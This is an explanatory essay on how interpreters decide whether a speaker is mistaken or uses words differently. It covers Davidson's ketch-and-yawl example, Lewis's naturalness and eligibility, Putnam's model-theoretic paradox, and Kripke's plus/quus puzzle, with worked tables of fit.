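# Naturalness and the attribution of error to speakers

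## What it takes for an interpreter to find a speaker mistaken

When someone says something that looks false, a listener can conclude either that the speaker has a false belief or that the speaker believes something true and is using a word in an unusual sense. Philosophers of language ask how an interpreter should choose between these explanations, and whether any fact makes one choice right. An interpreter who may give words any meaning can always choose one that makes the speaker's statement true, and so never has to find anyone mistaken. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a limit on that freedom in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). Some ways of grouping things follow real similarities between them, and Lewis held that words tend to stand for groupings of that kind. Philosophers call the degree to which a class or property groups things by real similarity its naturalness.

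Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, uses two kinds of sailing boat to illustrate the choice between finding a speaker mistaken and taking him to use a word differently. Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in how far back the smaller one stands. A ketch sails past, and your companion says "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast and so have a false belief about the boat. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he uses "yawl" differently from you and isn't mistaken about the boat.

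The remark by itself fits both explanations. An interpreter can at first observe only that the speaker accepts a certain sentence as true. Davidson compares that attitude to the result of two forces, what the sentence means to the speaker and what the speaker believes. A change in one can offset a change in the other. The companion would utter the same words whether he means yawl by "yawl" and believes that a yawl is passing, or means ketch and believes that a ketch is passing. Asking him to define a yawl helps in practice, but his definition is another sentence, and an interpreter determined to treat him as correct can reinterpret the words in that one too.

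### Interpretation, truth and fit

An interpretation, in the simple form that Lewis uses, assigns a thing to each name and a class of things to each general word. The interpretation and the facts together determine which of the speaker's sentences are true. "That boat is a yawl" is true on an interpretation if the thing assigned to "that boat" belongs to the class assigned to "yawl". A sentence can therefore be true on one interpretation and false on another, given the same facts.

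Fit is how well an interpretation matches what speakers say and when they say it. Suppose, using invented numbers for Davidson's example, that the companion has called 200 boats yawls over the years. Of these, 199 were yawls and one, today's, was a ketch. He has also looked at 150 other ketches and said of each that it was not a yawl. Four interpretations of "yawl" score as follows.

| Class assigned to "yawl" | True among his 200 "yawl" remarks | True among his 150 "not a yawl" remarks | Total of 350 |
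| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yawls | 199 | 150 | 349 |
| Ketches | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yawls and ketches together | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| The 200 boats he has called yawls | 200 | 150 | 350 |

The bottom row is a gerrymandered interpretation, which gives the word a miscellaneous class chosen to make the speaker's sentences true. It scores highest on fit, and would do so whatever he had said, because the interpreter chooses the class after hearing him. It would need a small adjustment if he had called the same boat a yawl on Monday and denied it on Tuesday. The ordinary candidates would swap places if he had called 200 ketches "yawls" over his lifetime. "Ketches" would then fit all of those remarks, and an interpreter would sensibly conclude that he uses the word in his own way.

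The table counts only true and false remarks. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, describes this as one version of fit, on which an interpretation should make true the sentences a community treats as obvious and false the ones it rejects. Lewis preferred to match sentences with the conditions under which people conventionally utter them. French speakers, for example, have a convention of saying "la neige est blanche" only when they believe that snow is white. Someone with a false belief can follow such a convention and still say something false, so this version allows for error from the start. It does so by treating the speakers' beliefs as already known, but an interpreter also needs a way to find those out.

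Even a perfect match between sentences and conditions is compatible with many interpretations. Williams explains this with permutations, which are reshufflings of all the things in the world. If we pair the passing ketch with a lamp-post on the quay, and pair everything else off in some such way, we can let "that boat" refer to the lamp-post and "yawl" apply to anything whose partner is a yawl. "That boat is a yawl" is then true exactly when the lamp-post's partner, the ketch, is a yawl. It isn't, so the sentence is still false. Permuted interpretations get what words refer to badly wrong, but they preserve the truth or falsity of every sentence, so errors remain errors. The list of 200 boats is worse for present purposes because it turns a false sentence into a true one.

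### Charity and its limits

Davidson addresses the interdependence of belief and meaning with a principle of charity, which says that, other things equal, an interpreter should interpret speakers as mostly right or reasonable. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the procedure as holding one factor steady while studying the other. The interpreter assumes that the speaker agrees with her about most things, then works out what the speaker's sentences mean. As a first approximation, she pairs each sentence with a condition that she believes holds exactly when the speaker accepts the sentence. For example, if speakers accept a sentence when it rains and reject it when it is dry, she tries "it's raining" as its meaning.

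Davidson thinks an interpreter has to count other people right in most matters to understand them at all. Without this charity, he thinks, she cannot start, because she cannot find any particular sentence of a speaker's mistaken until she has matched the speaker's sentences with some of her own. Lepore and Ludwig list the impossibility of massive error about the objective world among Davidson's main conclusions. In the 1974 paper itself, the phrase "massive error" concerns the interpreter. Davidson thinks it is meaningless to warn her that being charitable might lead her into such error. A related point applies to speakers. If a man thought that yawls were a sort of cheese, grew on trees and could sing, nobody would have a reason to take his word "yawl" as a word for boats, and so nobody would have a reason to credit him with false beliefs about boats.

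The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. Roughly, coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker consistent, and correspondence requires her to find that the speaker's beliefs correspond to the surroundings much as her own do. Correspondence causes the difficulty here. If more agreement makes an interpretation better, the list of 200 boats looks like the best interpretation available, and the speaker has then made no error for charity to make intelligible.

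Davidson tells the interpreter to maximise agreement, subject to simplicity, hunches about social conditioning, and what she knows about explicable error. A ketch is easy to misjudge in fog, so in fog she can let the companion be wrong. These limits are sensible but loose. Simplicity helps to rule out the list only if some vocabularies are better than others for measuring it. "Yawls" is a shorter dictionary entry than 200 descriptions of boats, but anyone can invent a single word for the listed boats, and then the two entries are equally short. Davidson also accepts that no general principle or evidence can force an interpreter to locate a difference in beliefs rather than in concepts. That suits his purpose of undermining the idea that people might have radically different conceptual schemes, but it is less useful to someone who wants to say that the companion was simply wrong about the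 boat.

Charity can also aim at reasonableness instead of truth. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, distinguishes crude charity from a sophisticated kind, on which an interpreter should credit a person with the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. Such an interpreter must sometimes attribute error. If a boatyard has fitted a dummy mast to a ketch to make it look like a yawl, a reasonable observer will falsely believe that it is a yawl, and the interpreter should attribute that belief to the observer. This kind of charity therefore depends on what "reasonable" means, and Lewis thought that naturalness was part of its meaning.

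### Naturalness and eligibility

Lewis uses examples to rank classes. The silver things form a very good class, the metal things a less select one, the green things a worse one, and the grue things a worse one still. "Grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented word. In one common version, it applies to things first examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. All these classes are far better than the countless utterly miscellaneous ones, whose members have nothing in common that sets them apart from everything else.

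To turn the ranking into a measure, Lewis starts from perfectly natural properties, which he expected physics to discover. His candidates included mass, charge, and the colour and flavour of quarks. Other properties are more natural the more briefly one can define them in terms of these. Williams offers a toy version that counts the connectives, such as "and" and "or", in the shortest definition. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, contrast being negatively charged with being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. On Williams's count, if negative charge is perfectly natural, it scores zero. The other property scores one for its "or", plus the connectives needed to define a spoon, presumably a great many. Cats, pencils and puddles also need long definitions, but Lewis thinks the worst miscellaneous classes would need far longer ones.

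According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, it is not at all obvious that this measure, length of definition, captures the intuitive idea of similarity, and Lewis did not defend the suggestion at any length. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, doubts that one scale can do everything Lewis wanted. People readily and reasonably generalise about colours, although colours matter little to the laws of physics. If the ease of reasonable generalisation is what bears on meaning, physics may be the wrong place to look for the scale.

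Eligibility is how suitable a thing or class is to be what a word refers to, and on Lewis's account it rises with naturalness. He took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who had suggested it as a way realists could answer Putnam's argument that an ideal theory cannot be false. Merrill treated eligibility as all-or-nothing, so any interpretation that uses an ineligible class is ruled out, while Lewis treated it as a matter of degree. For Lewis, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances assigning natural classes to words with making what people say true. On either view, a speaker can be wrong because the interpretations that would make the speaker right use unnatural classes, which disqualifies those interpretations for Merrill and counts against them for Lewis.

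In the boat example, 350 remarks are true if "yawl" refers to the 200 listed boats, and 349 are true if it refers to the class of yawls. One extra true remark isn't enough to justify a class that needs 200 separate descriptions, so "yawl" means yawl and the companion is wrong about the ketch. Lewis leaves it vague how naturalness should be weighed against the number of true remarks, and accepts that this makes reference somewhat indeterminate. He allows unnatural meanings when there is a good reason for them. People do refer with the word "grue", and Lewis himself refers to an object made up of his coffee, some ink, a sparrow and his left shoe.

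In this example, naturalness rules out a class of boats devised to make the companion correct whatever his record with the word. It doesn't help the interpreter choose between yawls and ketches, because as far as anyone can tell, neither class is more natural than the other. That choice depends on the companion's record with the word, his eyesight and the weather.

When a speaker's usage fits two interpretations equally well, naturalness might still break the tie. Williams takes up Hartry Field's argument that Newton's use of "mass" fit two quantities equally well: rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and relativistic mass, which grows with a body's speed. If Newton meant rest mass, he was wrong that momentum is always mass times velocity; if he meant relativistic mass, he was right about momentum but wrong that a body's mass stays the same as it speeds up. Williams thinks we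 will want to say that Newton was talking about rest mass, the quantity physicists now find more interesting. But Lewis uses the same example to show that a word can refer equally to two candidates, so even someone who accepts eligibility need not expect it to settle every case.

### Needed, enough, or one of several

Lewis's strongest claim is that an interpreter can find a speaker mistaken only if some properties are more natural than others. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* he writes that we have no notion how to solve the problem of interpretation if all properties are equally eligible. He shows in some detail that fit alone does not rule out preposterous interpretations, but he argues more briefly that naturalness is what must be added. He replies to those who would rely on causal links between words and things that causation depends on natural properties, so they need naturalness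 too. That reply will persuade only people who accept his theory of causation.

A bolder view, called reference magnetism, is that use and naturalness together determine meaning, so that a word means the most natural candidate that fits its use well enough. Many readers have attributed this view to Lewis. Weatherson thinks that they are mistaken about Lewis and that the view is false, though useful as a rule of thumb. He considers a language in which every ordinary sentence that people accept states a truth about some mathematical structure. The meanings in that language may be very natural, and its speakers are hardly ever wrong. Yet when O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, Daniels walks to the fridge, and only a belief about beer explains the walk. Weatherson concludes that the theory fails whether "use" is understood narrowly or broadly. If use covers only the observable circumstances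 of an utterance, adding naturalness does not rule out the mathematical language. If it covers what people come to believe and do, naturalness has already helped to settle what they believe and has nothing left to add.

Naturalness may also be only one of several ways to explain how a speaker can be mistaken. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis could have dropped it without much damage. He illustrates the magnetic view with the word "tiger", which could mean tiger or could mean animal that looks like a tiger from a distance. On the second meaning, someone fooled by a distant animal says nothing false in calling it a tiger. A believer in magnetism rules out this meaning by appealing to the greater naturalness of tigers. Schwarz would start instead from the conventions that people follow when they speak and from ordinary assumptions about what people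 believe and want, and he expects these to leave little serious indeterminacy. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) has a similar but broader aim, and offers versions of Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, that do without natural properties.

The ketch example does not settle whether Lewis or Schwarz is right, because they agree that the companion was wrong. Lewis can reject the list of 200 boats because it is unnatural, and Schwarz can reject it because no community of sailors has a convention of using "yawl" for exactly those boats.

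## Putnam's argument that an ideal theory cannot be false

Hilary Putnam's argument concerns everything that a person or community believes, rather than a single doubtful remark like the one Davidson's companion made about a boat. He imagined an ideal theory that is complete and consistent, predicts every observation correctly, and is as simple and plausible as anyone could wish, and asked whether it could still be false. Metaphysical realists, as Putnam defines them, think it could, because the world may differ from even the best theory in ways that nobody can detect. Putnam argued that it could not, because if a theory's words may stand for anything that makes the theory true, there will nearly always be something for them to stand for.

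Putnam presented the argument in a 1976 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Lewis thought the conclusion incredible. He compared the argument to a proof that there are no people, where everyone knows in advance that some step is wrong and the challenge is to find it. An interpreter has her own reason to look for the wrong step, because if the argument is sound, she could hardly ever find that a speaker's consistent body of beliefs was false as a whole.

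### Global descriptivism

Lewis builds the argument from an ordinary account of how new words get their referents. A detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things. His listeners already understand the rest of the sentence, and "Jack the Ripper" refers to whoever did those things. If nobody fits the description perfectly, the name can refer to the person who fits it best. If two people fit it equally well, the name refers equally to both. A detective who suspects a couple can introduce two names at once, "Jack" and "Jill", by describing what each did and how they are related.

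This is local descriptivism, and it allows a theory to be false in many ways. Suppose the detective believes that one man committed five murders, when five unconnected men committed one each. No one fits his description much better than anyone else. The words "man", "murder" and "five" still mean what they meant before he formed his theory, so the theory is false.

Local descriptivism explains new words by means of old ones, so it can't explain how the language as a whole came to refer to anything. Global descriptivism explains every word at once. It begins with total theory, which is roughly everything that speakers accept, and holds that their words refer to whatever makes total theory true, or as close to true as possible. Lewis doesn't specify exactly what total theory contains. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, takes it to be the platitudes from every walk of life,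 the sentences people think too obvious to question. Either way, no word has an already settled meaning that could be used to show that claims made with the other words are false. Lewis illustrates this with a joke about a theorist who hears that Mr Z has found a counterexample. The theorist replies that Mr Z has misinterpreted him, because he intended his words to have no counterexamples.

Lewis reaches Putnam's conclusion by adding one premise, that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. A world satisfies a theory if it contains things and classes that make the theory true on some interpretation. A consistent theory is true in some model, which is a collection of objects together with an interpretation of the theory's words that uses those objects. The objects can be of any sort, including numbers. We can pair each object with a different thing in the world and let each word stand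 for the partners of whatever it stood for in the model. The theory is then true of the world, because the things in the world are related under the new interpretation just as their partners are in the model.

The word "almost" appears twice because the proof has two exceptions. An inconsistent theory has no model to copy, and some worlds have too few things to form a copy of a consistent theory's model. The second exception matters less because of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which Putnam cites and which implies that any infinite world is big enough for any consistent theory. For all that Putnam has shown, then, a theory could still be false by describing a finite world as infinite. Lewis takes little comfort from this, since people had supposed that they could be wrong about more than how many things there are.

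Lewis notes that M. H. A. Newman gave the same argument in 1928, apart from the mathematical detail about size. Newman was replying to Bertrand Russell, who thought we know only the structure of the physical causes of our perceptions. Newman objected that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure, so knowing only the structure would amount to little more than knowing how many things there are.

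The proof doesn't use the assumption that the theory is ideal, so a community with a consistent but absurd total theory would also be right about everything. Lewis suspects that Putnam had a different version in mind, on which words refer to whatever would make the final theory true, meaning the theory people would reach if they kept improving it forever. Speakers today could then be mistaken, because the final theory might contradict them, but nobody could be mistaken in accepting the final theory.

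### Four animals

PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* distinguishes an argument that reshuffles the things in the world from one that relies on theorems about models. The first is the permutation argument described earlier, under which a speaker's errors remain errors. In an example that shows how the second differs, a speaker describes four animals on Monday.

| Animal | Kind | State on Monday |
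| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Tom) | Cat | Asleep |
| 2 | Cat | Awake |
| 3 | Dog | Asleep |
| 4 | Dog | Awake |

He says "Tom is a cat", "Every cat is asleep" and "Some dog is not asleep". On the ordinary interpretation, the first and third sentences are true, and the second is false because animal 2 is awake.

Permuting the animals doesn't change which sentences are true. If we swap 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 throughout, "Every cat is asleep" is still false, because animal 4 now counts as a cat but not as asleep. Four animals can be permuted in 24 ways, including leaving them all in place, and in every case this sentence is false and the other two are true.

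Williams gives the general proof. Let φ be any permutation, and suppose that a name ordinarily refers to *a*. On the permuted interpretation, the name refers to φ(*a*), and a predicate applies to a thing *x* exactly when it ordinarily applies to φ⁻¹(*x*). A sentence that combines the name and the predicate is therefore true on the permuted interpretation exactly when the predicate ordinarily applies to φ⁻¹(φ(*a*)), which is *a*. The sentence is ordinarily true under the same condition, and the result extends step by step to more complicated sentences.

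The "hole argument" about general relativity raises a similar puzzle about reshuffling. In it, two models differ only within one region of spacetime, and both are equally good solutions that fit the same observations. Cheng and Read (2026) discuss the two puzzles together in *The Hole Argument and Putnam's Paradox*.

The argument that threatens the possibility of error replaces the ordinary interpretation with a new one built from scratch. "Tom" can refer to any of the four animals. Each of "cat", "dog" and "asleep" can stand for any of 16 classes, from the empty class to the class of all four. That gives 4 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 16,384 interpretations. All three sentences are true if Tom belongs to the class for "cat", that class lies within the class for "asleep", and some member of the class for "dog" lies outside the class for "asleep". If the class for "asleep" has *k* members, there are *k*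 choices for "Tom", 2^(k−1) classes for "cat" that include him and stay within the class for "asleep", and 16 − 2^k classes for "dog".

| Members in the class for "asleep" | Classes of that size | Choices for "Tom" and "cat" together | Choices for "dog" | Interpretations that make all three true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 56 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 288 |
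| 3 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 384 |
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 728, or about one interpretation in 22. Both exceptions to Lewis's premise occur in this small example. If the speaker adds "Tom is not a cat", the total falls to zero. It also falls to zero in a world with only one animal, because his sentences require one thing that is asleep and another that isn't.

Many of the 728 interpretations give several words strange meanings at once, but reinterpreting "asleep" alone is enough to remove the speaker's error. If "Tom", "cat" and "dog" keep their usual meanings, "asleep" can stand for animals 1 and 2, for 1, 2 and 3, or for 1, 2 and 4. Animals 1 and 2 are the cats, so on the first of these interpretations the speaker's false sentence becomes the truism that every cat is a cat. The class of cats is not gerrymandered, and Lewis gives it as an example of a moderately natural class. If these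 three sentences were all we had from the speaker, naturalness would not give us a reason to say that he was wrong.

The speaker's later usage can supply one. Suppose that on each of the next 20 days he correctly says whether each animal is asleep, and that each animal is asleep on ten of those days. We now have 83 remarks in all.

| What "asleep" applies to | True on Monday (of 3) | True later (of 80) | Total (of 83) |
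| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whatever is asleep at the time | 2 | 80 | 82 |
| Cats | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| Cats on Monday, and whatever is asleep at the time from Tuesday on | 3 | 80 | 83 |

The varied usage alone eliminates "cats", because the speaker keeps saying that cats are awake. Usage can't eliminate the interpretation in the last row, which changes on Tuesday much as "grue" changes at its date. Naturalness counts against that interpretation, and if it outweighs one extra true remark, the speaker was wrong on Monday. In this example, the conclusion that the speaker made an error depends on both usage and naturalness.

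### Lewis's constraint and the charge of "just more theory"

Lewis concludes from the argument that global descriptivism is false, or at best part of the truth about reference. Something besides the speakers' theory must limit what their words refer to, and it must be able to exclude every interpretation that makes the theory true. Lewis proposes eligibility as this limit. If words refer only to fairly natural things and classes, a theory might be true on none of the remaining interpretations, so the speakers who hold it run a real risk of being wrong.

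Many philosophers would look for the limit in causation instead, and say that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Lewis prefers to put causal relations into the descriptions that speakers associate with words, so that the description "the trees that are the source of my uses of 'beech'" helps fix what "beech" refers to. That adds sentences to total theory without limiting how anyone may interpret them, so he needs a different constraint. He also discusses how a causal theory can remove errors. Imagine a brain in a vat, fed its experiences by a computer, that thinks "I am in Vienna". If its word "Vienna" refers to the part of the program that causes the word, the brain has made no mistake about the Austrian city. Lewis accepts that a causal theory may remove the error for some of the brain's names, but he knows of no causal theory that would do the same for "in"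 and the rest of the language. He adds that causal theories usually make it easy to be wrong about the things we refer to.

Putnam replies to any proposed constraint that it is "just more theory". Suppose we tell the speaker that his words refer only to eligible classes. If he believes us, he adds the sentence "'Asleep' refers to an eligible class" to his total theory. We then have one more sentence to make true, and one more word, "eligible", that we can interpret however we need to. If "asleep" stands for animals 1, 2 and 4, we can let "eligible" apply to that class, which makes the new sentence true, so adding it rules out no interpretation.

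Lewis answers that Putnam has mistaken what the constraint is. An interpretation must conform to the constraint, rather than make a statement of the constraint true. Whether animals 1, 2 and 4 share a real similarity doesn't depend on what anyone means by "eligible".

A sceptic can then ask how the words in Lewis's answer got their reference. Lewis, following Michael Devitt, concedes that he can't win such a dispute, because each answer consists of more words and invites the same challenge. But his account might still be correct, and if it is, the words that state it refer in the way it describes. So Putnam has not ruled out a constraint on reference. This doesn't show that eligibility is the right constraint, and Lewis claims only that some constraint must be right, because the alternative is incredible.

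Lewis takes the main lesson of the paradox to be that people do not decide how reference works. What they say and think determines neither what they refer to nor how reference is fixed. He thinks a more serious worry lies behind the "just more theory" reply, which is that people may seem to decide how reference works because language is a human convention. If they did, any constraint on reference would hold only because they had stipulated it, and the stipulation would itself be part of total theory.

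An obvious difficulty for eligibility is that people had words for cats and books long before they had any for the colour or flavour of quarks, although the quark properties are far more natural on Lewis's account. Lewis answers that the correct interpretation is the one that does best on eligibility and fit together. Cats and pencils are only moderately eligible, because it takes long chains of definitions to reach them from the most natural properties, but unlike quark colour, they fit what people were saying. *Lewis on magnetism* calls the resulting theory "magnetised global descriptivism" and denies that it was ever Lewis's considered view.

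Williams draws on Lewis's account of laws of nature to explain why natural classes should be favoured when interpreting what people mean. Suppose that *T* is the correct theory of microphysics, and that *T′* adds a law about what an atom would do if it travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so the two theories fit the facts equally well. Lewis holds that the laws are those of the theory that best combines simplicity, strength and fit, and *T* is better because it is simpler. One could shorten *T′* to the single axiom "Something is *P*" by inventing a predicate *P* that applies to things just when *T′* is true. Lewis rules this out by requiring a theory's basic vocabulary to stand for fundamental properties. Inventing one word for the 200 boats in the earlier example was the same trick. If the correct interpretation of a language is likewise the best theory of how people use its sentences,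 gerrymandered interpretations are worse because they are complicated when written out in full.

Lewis's statement of the constraint covers names and predicates. He notes, crediting Robert Farrell, that Putnam had no right to treat logical words such as "every" as already understood. In the example of the animals, reinterpreting these words is enough to remove the error. If "every" and "some" range only over animals 1, 3 and 4, all three of the speaker's sentences are true, even with the usual meanings of "cat", "dog" and "asleep". People often restrict "every" in this way, as when someone says that every seat is taken and means the seats in one carriage. *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* argues that ranking candidate meanings for predicates by naturalness, which it calls "predicate naturalism", is not enough to give quantifiers a determinate meaning. It contrasts this with "logical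 naturalism", on which candidate meanings for logical words also differ in naturalness.

### Van Fraassen on one's own language

Bas van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox: Metaphysical Realism Revamped and Evaded*, thinks we don't need natural classes to escape the paradox when the theory is in our own language. He begins with Putnam's instruction to pick a model and map its objects onto the pieces of the world. Such a mapping can exist without our being able to identify it. For example, many functions assign coordinates to the points on a geometrical sphere, but we can't choose one by naming a North Pole, because nothing distinguishes one point from another. We can do this on the Earth because we have independent ways of picking out a place.

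Van Fraassen then presents Putnam with a dilemma. If we can't describe the things in the world, we can't specify any interpretation that assigns them to our words. If we can describe them, we can also tell right interpretations from wrong ones. An interpretation is wrong unless it assigns cats to our word "cat". In the example above, we described animal 2 as awake, so an interpretation that puts it in the class for "asleep" is wrong as an interpretation of our English. None of the 728 interpretations gives all four words their ordinary meanings. If we had said "Every cat is asleep" ourselves, we would have been wrong.

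Van Fraassen calls sentences like "'Cat' denotes cats" pragmatic tautologies. English might have developed so that "cat" denoted gnats, so the sentence doesn't state a necessary truth. But nobody who uses the word as part of their own language can coherently deny the sentence. For the same reason, he thinks it makes no sense to worry that there might be green things that our word "green" doesn't apply to.

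This way out is available only for a language we already use. Van Fraassen imagines anthropologists who have nothing but recordings of an unfamiliar language, and thinks it obvious that they can't arrive at a unique translation. He also describes a Dutch speaker, Piet, who asks in Dutch whether the English word "cat" is a word for cats. Piet can find out only by empirical inquiry, although the English version of the question is trivial for his informant Jane. An interpreter who wonders whether someone else has made a mistake is in Piet's position. She may start by assuming that another English speaker means what she means, but Davidson's companion also spoke English, and he may have used "yawl" for ketches. Van Fraassen explains how we can find fault with our own theories better than he explains how we find fault with other people's.

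Van Fraassen also denies that Lewis's question about the language as a whole needs an answer. He argues that if an account of how words enter a language is correct for every stage of its growth, nothing is left to explain. The question would be harder to avoid for creatures that developed from crystals within a few days and already seemed to have a language and a theory of the world, but nothing like that happened to us. This is a good reply if Lewis was asking about history, but it's less convincing if he was asking what makes it true, at any given time, that a word refers to one thing and not another. An interpreter who meets a stranger still faces that question, and usually knows little about how the stranger's words developed.

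Van Fraassen also discusses Lewis's earlier account of scientific terms. Suppose that "hydrogen", "oxygen" and "atom" are new words in the toy theory that water consists of hydrogen atoms and oxygen atoms. Lewis would replace the theory with the claim that exactly one selection of properties is related to water in the way the theory describes. If any class can count as a property, many selections are related to water in that way, so the claim is false. Van Fraassen points out that almost every scientific theory would then be false on Lewis's account. The same abundance of classes makes total theory too easily true, and Lewis needs natural classes to prevent both results. Van Fraassen would rather give up the account. He thinks that people can learn to use new scientific terms without defining them by old ones.

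### Could ordinary talk be about numbers?

Lewis's ranking places the ordinary interpretation above any permuted version of it, because the permuted version always takes longer to write out in fundamental terms. It needs all the symbols of the ordinary interpretation, plus more to describe the permutation. Williams therefore looks for an interpretation that isn't a version of the ordinary one. Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, explains how Williams finds it. The logician Leon Henkin showed how to construct a model for any consistent set of sentences from the names in the language itself. Williams replaces the names with natural numbers, which gives an interpretation on which every sentence people think too obvious to question is a truth of arithmetic.

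The three sentences about the animals show how this could work. Suppose "Tom" refers to the number 1, "cat" to the numbers below 3, "asleep" to the numbers below 5, and "dog" to the numbers above 5. "Every cat is asleep" then means that every number below 3 is below 5, which is true no matter how many cats are awake. If a whole community thought it obvious that the sun travels round the earth, a similar interpretation would make that belief true. Weatherson's objection to reference magnetism used a language of the same general kind.

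Lewis could reply that an arithmetical interpretation of a whole language would be extremely complicated. Williams answers by describing a possible world exactly like ours from quarks upwards, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. In a further world those particles consist of smaller ones still, and so on. People in all these worlds accept the same platitudes. With each added layer, however, the definition of "cat" in fundamental terms grows longer, because it has to go through one more level, while the arithmetical definitions stay the same length. Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary interpretation of the language needs 1,000 connectives in our world and doubles in length with each added layer, while the arithmetical one needs a million in every world. After ten layers the ordinary interpretation needs 1,024,000, so the arithmetical one is simpler.

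Williams calls such places Pythagorean worlds. Their inhabitants would live among cats and dogs just like ours but would talk only about numbers. Our own world might be one of them, since we don't know how long the real definitions are or whether physics has reached the bottom layer. In a Pythagorean world, eligibility settles the reference that permutations threatened to leave unsettled, but it assigns words the wrong referents. Lewis introduced this constraint so that theories could be false, yet here it makes the inhabitants' platitudes true.

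Drobňák replies that Williams has shown only that the arithmetical interpretation fits the platitudes in all these worlds, whatever their deepest physics is like. Williams's argument also requires the interpretation to be equally natural in all of them, and that doesn't follow. Lewis looks to physics for the fundamental terms, so if no chain of definitions connects the arithmetical interpretation to physics, it has no degree of naturalness and can't be included in the comparison.

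Williams says in a footnote that he is treating the mathematical vocabulary as perfectly natural. Drobňák objects that Williams is then comparing lengths in different units. If one high jumper is measured in centimetres and another in inches, we can't tell from the numbers alone who jumped higher. Similarly, we learn nothing by comparing 2,000 connectives between mathematical terms with 2,500 between physical ones without a rate of conversion, which nobody has supplied. Drobňák therefore proposes a condition of fundamental uniformity, which requires candidates for comparison to have definitions in the same fundamental terms.

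To meet that condition, an arithmetical interpretation would need definitions of numbers in the language of particle physics. Drobňák admits that this is a strange requirement. His best suggestion is to define each number by its role in a larger theory that also mentions physical things, and then to define those physical things. Such a definition contains several others, so he expects it to be several times longer than a direct one. The arithmetical interpretation would need these longer definitions for every predicate, while the ordinary interpretation would need them only for some. An extra layer of physics would presumably lengthen both interpretations, which removes the advantage Williams relied on.

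Drobňák is right that a constant fit doesn't guarantee a constant degree of naturalness. But his comparison of lengths is an expectation, since nobody has written out either set of definitions. The uniformity condition also depends on Lewis's view that only physics supplies fundamental properties. Theodore Sider, whom Drobňák cites, argues that some mathematical notions are fundamental too. If so, a single list of fundamental terms could include both physical and mathematical terms, and we could use it to define the arithmetical interpretation briefly. Drobňák would still want a rate of conversion between the two kinds of term. But Lewis's measure already counts connectives between terms for mass, charge and quark colour without such a rate, so it isn't clear why mathematical terms should need one.

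In his later paper on eligibility, Williams considers changes to how eligibility is measured. Lewis's defenders could count some large-scale properties as perfectly natural, or treat comparisons of naturalness as basic instead of deriving them from definitions. Either change would stop the meaning of "cat" from depending on how deep physics goes. A third proposal makes eligibility parochial by measuring it from concepts that matter to the interpreters. That would also keep ordinary talk about cats from being interpreted as arithmetic, but it gives up Lewis's idea that the world alone determines which classes are eligible.

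## A pupil's wrong sum: mistaken addition or a different rule

A pupil has answered sums with small numbers correctly all year. When his teacher asks him for 68 + 57, he writes 5, and she marks it wrong because the sum is 125. But suppose he has been using the plus sign for another operation that agrees with addition on every sum he has done so far and gives 5 for this one. Then his answer is correct by his own rule, and the teacher has misunderstood his "+". In the ketch case, an interpreter could ask about the fog and the man's eyesight, but here the pupil can see the whole question, and nobody disputes what either operation gives.

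### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke described such an operation in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he sets out an argument that he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. He called it quaddition, or "quus", and defined it as follows:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

In the argument, a sceptic challenges someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and who now answers "125" to "68 + 57". The sceptic replies that the right answer is 5, because the person has always meant quus by "plus" and has just become confused. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125. He asks which function the person's "+" stood for, and he wants a fact about the person that settles it. He lets the person assume a perfect memory, because he doubts that there is such a fact,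 not just that anyone could find it out.

Past answers can't settle the matter, because both functions give the same result for every sum in the record, such as 50 for 20 + 30. A longer record doesn't help, because once someone has added numbers up to 99, the sceptic can move the boundary from 57 to 100. The person also never told himself in advance what to say about 68 + 57. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's admission that he had given himself only a finite number of examples.

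The sceptic can also reinterpret a general instruction for adding. Suppose the instruction for adding x and y is to count out x marbles, count out y more, push the two heaps together and count them all. The sceptic can say that by "count" the person may have meant "quount", a procedure that matches counting for all the heaps he has dealt with but gives 5 for this one. Any further instruction that explains "count" will contain words that the sceptic can reinterpret too.

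### Reading a rule off dispositions

Many philosophers reply that what someone means depends on the answers he would give as well as the ones he has given. On this dispositional view, a person means addition by "+" if he would answer any question of the form "x + y" with the sum. Even if nobody has ever asked him for 68 + 57, he would say "125" if asked, so he means addition.

Kripke's sceptic objects that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many sums, because people die and some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. These dispositions fit addition, but also a function that gives the sum for all the numbers he could manage in a lifetime and 5 for the rest. The dispositional theorist can add that the person would give the right sum if he had a bigger brain and a longer life. The sceptic replies that nobody knows what such a person would say, and he might go mad. If the theorist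 stipulates that he would still carry out his present intentions, she has assumed that he already intends to add, which is what she set out to explain.

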